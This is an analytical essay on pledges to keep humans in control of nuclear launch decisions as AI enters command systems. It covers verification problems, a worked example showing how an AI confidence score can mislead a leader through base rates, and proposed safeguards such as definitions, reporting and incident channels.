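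Western governments have also prepared for the death of their leaders. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, but a commander has to conclude that the government is gone, open the letter and act on it. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is the closest parallel to an automatic Perimeter. It requires an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry it out.

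It is also unclear whether Perimeter counts as AI. Mennesson and Harjani use the term for systems trained on large amounts of data, as opposed to those that follow rules written in advance. Perimeter dates from the 1980s and checks a few fixed conditions, so it belongs to the second group, and a pledge limited to AI might not cover it. The Lima sentence is not limited to AI, and the UN resolution explicitly covers command systems with or without it, but Russia is not a party to the first and voted against the second.

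## Whether a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons would constrain behaviour

A government that promises human control of nuclear weapons may be promising up to four things: that no machine will authorise a launch, that no machine will transmit or execute a launch order unless a person acts, that AI will not recommend options to the leader, and that AI will not assess whether an attack is under way. A government can keep some of these promises while breaking others. The ratings in the table are judgements because governments reveal little about their command systems.

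| Promise | Who could see a breach | Gain from breaking it | Time needed to reverse compliance | Closest past pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine authorises a launch | Insiders, unless the state announced it | Low for most leaders | Long to build the system, moments to switch it on | American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 |
| No machine transmits or executes an order without human action | Insiders, and visitors if the human step is physical | Moderate | Days or more for a physical step, moments for software | Stand-down of American Minuteman II missiles, 1991 |
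| AI does not recommend options | Hardly anyone | High | Moments | China's promise on commercial cyber theft, 2015 |
| AI does not assess warning of attack | Hardly anyone | High | Moments | Ban on biological weapons, 1972 |

### The decision that leaders want to keep

Leaders have a selfish reason to keep a promise not to let AI authorise a nuclear launch, because breaking it would mean sharing a power they now hold alone. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that governments have good incentives to adopt safeguards that protect a commander's control. But commanders often resist safeguards that limit what they can order.

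In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Chris McGuire traced the American pledge to his 2021 suggestion that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would want to use AI that way. He thinks the pledge got into the 2022 policy review almost by accident, because officials there "had bigger fish to fry". The United States was giving up something it did not want, as it had with biological weapons in 1969. Su and colleagues report that in December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical", which leaves room for Russia to change its mind.

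A few governments might still gain from breaking the first promise. A threat of nuclear attack against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. A machine that launches automatically would make the threat easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the general public in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

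People may answer a survey differently from how they would act in a war. But two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs an automatic system to deter attacks on Washington, so the idea has some support outside Russia. An automated threat deters only a rival who knows about it, so a government that wanted this advantage would have to announce the system or at least hint at it. The first promise would therefore more probably end in open withdrawal than in a secret breach.

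### Carrying out the order

Crews and officers protect a leader against a launch caused by a hacker or a technical fault, but they can also refuse an order. Automating their role would remove the risk of refusal and save some time. A promise to keep humans in the launch process is easiest to trust where the human step is physical, as it was in 1991 when American crews pinned open the ignition switches of 450 missiles. If the step is a click on a screen, a software update could remove it.

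Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control in Joe Biden's White House, described a harder case in the same interview, in which a president approves a single attack plan and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their targets without further approval. He said the United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way, but planners might see benefits in them in a few decades. McGuire expects that once nuclear weapons "start flying", leaders will delegate decisions and AI may make many of them. The second promise could therefore hold in peacetime but lapse in war, as the rules on submarine warfare did.

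### Advice and warning

Militaries have much more reason to use AI for advice and warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI's role in American nuclear forces will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. In a policy brief on Chinese thinking, Yuan (2026) describes generative AI as core support for producing advice and tracking a changing battlefield. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the American pledge as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command systems, because he thinks AI will greatly improve early warning.

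It is unclear how far the US military has integrated AI into nuclear operations. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). The same year, two analysts told War on the Rocks that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Both statements could be true, since the command analyses a lot of data that is never used in a launch decision.

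A breach of the third promise would be hard to identify because the same planning software can serve conventional and nuclear forces. China's 2015 promise on cyber theft had a similar weakness, since it forbade spying for commercial gain but allowed other spying. The fourth promise has the same problem as the 1972 germ weapons ban, which permitted defensive research that looked much like the forbidden kind. Software that tracks missiles for missile defence could also be used to warn a leader that a nuclear attack has begun. Existing early-warning systems are already semi-automated (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*), so governments would also have to agree on where ordinary automation ends and AI begins.

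Even a government that meant to keep these two promises might not know whether it had broken them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and that many non-nuclear systems feed into them. A language model might summarise intelligence for an unrelated purpose, and the summary might reach a nuclear planner without a label showing that AI produced it. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

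### A warning with a confidence score

A government could keep its pledge while human judgement plays a smaller role, as a hypothetical example shows. A country plans to launch its silo-based missiles before an enemy's warheads can destroy them. After detecting an attack, it has 15 minutes to launch. Officers spend five minutes comparing satellite and radar data, the leader has six minutes to decide, and the order takes four minutes to reach the crews.

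The enemy then moves its missile submarines closer, which cuts the total time to 10 minutes. That leaves too little time for the officers' check. Without a faster one, the country would have to stop relying on a quick launch, so it buys software that compares the data in seconds and sends the leader a confidence score. The leader still makes the decision and has six minutes to do so.

This arrangement complies with the Lima sentence. It may also comply with the broader Western pledge if an officer looks at the score before passing it on. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) describes a similar chain with no humans between the sensors and the leader. Lin says it technically meets the requirement for a human in the loop but is "hardly reassuring", because the leader must rely solely on the system's output. People also tend to defer too much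 to computers (automation bias).

The score itself can mislead. Assume that the software recognises 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Its engineers have no real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they use simulations, half of them attacks and half harmless events. In that mixture an alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time, and this is the score the leader sees. In real life, the chance that an alarm is right also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand:

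P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99p ÷ [0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p)]

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how likely an attack was that day before the alarm sounded. On a quiet day, when an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the alarm has only about a 9 percent chance of being right. In a crisis, when an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the alarm has about a 91 percent chance of being right. The screen shows 99.99 percent in both cases. Officers with five minutes to spare could have asked whether an attack made political sense, which satellites and radars do not measure.

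A false alarm in November 1979 illustrates the same weakness. A training tape somehow ended up running on an operational American warning computer. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic tape imitates the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to find the mistake.

Faster software could also have helped the leader. If the enemy's submarines had stayed where they were, the software would have freed five minutes, which the government could have given to the leader or to officers checking the software's work. Vaddi hopes that AI will give presidents more time in this way. Whether it does depends on how a government uses the time it saves, which no existing pledge covers. A government could promise that a separate team will assess the raw data before seeing the score.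 But the team would need several minutes, and in the example the government bought the software because it no longer had that much time.

### Is the narrow promise worth having?

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient". In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he complains that governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to account. He fears that AI will distort the information and choices that reach leaders, and he wants binding commitments because a new government can change a national policy. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), from the association's journal, similarly calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

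Shanahan also sees the pledge as a beginning. He wrote in 2025 that the gravest risks, such as automated launch authority, are "relatively easy to proscribe". In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". In the worked example, this danger remains after a government has kept the first promise.

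A harsher criticism is that the pledge does harm by making people feel safe. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, say that without benchmarks and rules such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Su and colleagues report a different objection from officials of some non-nuclear countries, who said privately that a focus on human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped its sentence on human control from a 2023 declaration on military AI while it was seeking those countries' support. The first criticism would be stronger if there were evidence that a government had neglected its warning systems because of the pledge, but nobody has produced any.

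The Perry World House project at the University of Pennsylvania is more hopeful, suggesting that governments might find more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on other AI or nuclear questions. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, although they have not formally renounced it. The project considers the usual obstacles to agreement overstated. Militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will still be changing for years. Much of the technology is also commercial, and negotiators could refer to testing standards that are already partly public.

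Slow adoption of AI is a good argument for acting now on launch systems, which take years to replace. The argument is less convincing for AI used to give advice, because an analyst can start using a language model long before anyone rebuilds the command system around it.

A government that keeps a pledge nobody can check may also put itself at a disadvantage. It would go without faster warning and better plans while a rival that cheated had both, much as Moscow built germ weapons while benefiting from other countries' restraint. Lin makes part of this argument when he says that the benefits of an agreement would have to outweigh the risk of giving up useful capabilities. He concludes that countries should not rely on mutual promises to limit AI.

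This objection is weak against the first promise, which most leaders would keep anyway. It is strongest against a ban on AI in planning, where a country that cheated could gain a military advantage. It is weaker for warning systems, because a false alarm endangers the country whose system produced it. A government that refuses to rely on an untested score makes itself safer even if its rival relies on one. A rival's breach may not even harm that government, since each side benefits if the other's software correctly rejects false alarms.

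Lin therefore recommends self-restraint. He considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes matter little, people have time to review the output, they can check it against known facts, and the rest of the system works without it. Software that predicts when a missile part will fail meets most of these conditions, while the score in the example meets almost none.

The pledge also lacks the reciprocity that kept older limits in place. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argues that it was never an attractive bargain for Beijing, because Washington had already made the same promise unilaterally. If China broke the pledge by automating its launch decisions, an American president would hardly respond in kind by giving up his own authority over launches.

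### What could make the pledge firmer

Most of the proposed improvements have some precedent, but few of the precedents would reveal a breach.

| Measure | Precedent | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | Parallel American and Chinese glossaries of AI terms | Whether both sides mean the same thing |
| National law and procedure | American legislation and a 2022 review of nuclear safeguards | What officials must do, and whom legislators can question |
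| Exchanged descriptions of safeguards | Coded locks on nuclear weapons | How a safeguard is supposed to work |
| Regular reports | Progress reports on the 1991 tactical weapons cuts | Changes over time, if the reports stay detailed |
| Incident channels | The 1963 hotline and a 2013 link for cyber incidents | How a government explains a failure |
| Checks that reveal no secrets | A sensor designed for the 1987 missile treaty | Whether a physical human step exists |

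Definitions would help most where the current wording is vaguest. After the Shenzhen summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how their understanding would work. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met unofficially since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, each team compiled its own list of terms so that the other could see exactly what it meant. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses. Focusing on uses makes sense because the same software may be harmless in maintenance but dangerous in a warning centre.

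A definition of human control could draw on the talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 United Nations report in which states said that people need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement and interrupt the system. By that standard, the leader in the example would not be in control, because a score alone is not enough information.

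National law can be stricter than a declaration but binds only one side. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to forbid spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system. A spending ban is more useful than a statement of policy because auditors can check how money is spent. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to adopt a standard method for assessing AI risks in nuclear command systems. Both measures would reassure Americans more than they would reassure China or Russia, which would have to trust American officials to apply them.

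Governments could also describe their safeguards to one another. Su and colleagues cite permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right codes, as something nuclear powers have cooperated on before. An official can explain how these devices work without revealing the codes, and a rival has good reason to copy them because they protect its control over its own weapons. Methods of testing warning software for false alarms might spread in the same way.

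Kimball proposes that nuclear powers regularly report their use of AI, and the precautions they have taken, to a standing group of government experts. He also wants independent audits. The reporting could break down, as it did in the exchange of reports after 1991, when Russia's became less informative and then stopped. But a government that stopped reporting would at least give others a reason to ask why.

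Incident channels are the easiest measure to agree on, and Washington and Beijing announced one for AI in September 2026. That month, American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The experts built on the Lima principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). A channel could prevent a disastrous mistake, but only if the message reaches the people reading the warning, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews.

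Su and colleagues also suggest rules for behaviour, modelled on the American-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). Such rules might keep AI-guided drones away from missile submarines and warning radars. The other side could often see a breach of these rules for itself, but not a breach of a promise about software. Su and colleagues also propose a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. It might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, so that a state could not evade it by calling a weapon conventional.

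### The problem of inspecting software

Lin considers any international limit on AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can count silos, but an inspector can tell what a computer is doing only by viewing the code it is running, and a determined government could disguise that code's purpose. Machine learning makes this harder because what a system learns is stored as a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. Few governments would allow such an inspection anyway, since it could show a rival how to disable the command system.

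The objection is largely right for the third and fourth promises. Staff at a warning centre could install a new program hours after the centre passed inspection, just as missile crews can restore their targets within moments of a detargeting check.

The second promise is easier to check because some of its safeguards involve people and hardware. Visitors could watch a launch drill at a training centre and see that two officers have to act, without learning any codes. The sensor designed for the 1987 missile treaty was a similar compromise between checking and secrecy. A drill would not prove that operational centres work the same way, but a government would have to build and staff a false version to deceive its visitors.

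Kimball wants AI that assists early warning to remain physically disconnected from launch authority by barriers he calls "firebreaks". These would stop a faulty program from launching a missile directly and could be easier to demonstrate than the program's contents. But in the worked example, the software is connected to the missiles only through a leader who trusts its score, so a firebreak would not prevent the mistake.

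The best protection against a misleading warning may therefore be a rule that makes launching take longer, without mentioning AI. If crews needed hours to fit warheads to missiles, a false alarm could not cause a launch within minutes, whatever software produced it. Satellites could sometimes detect the preparations. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would have less need to launch on warning. Governments seem to be moving the other way. Su and colleagues find that states that plan for prompt retaliation appear more committed to it than before, and China is putting missiles into its new silos.
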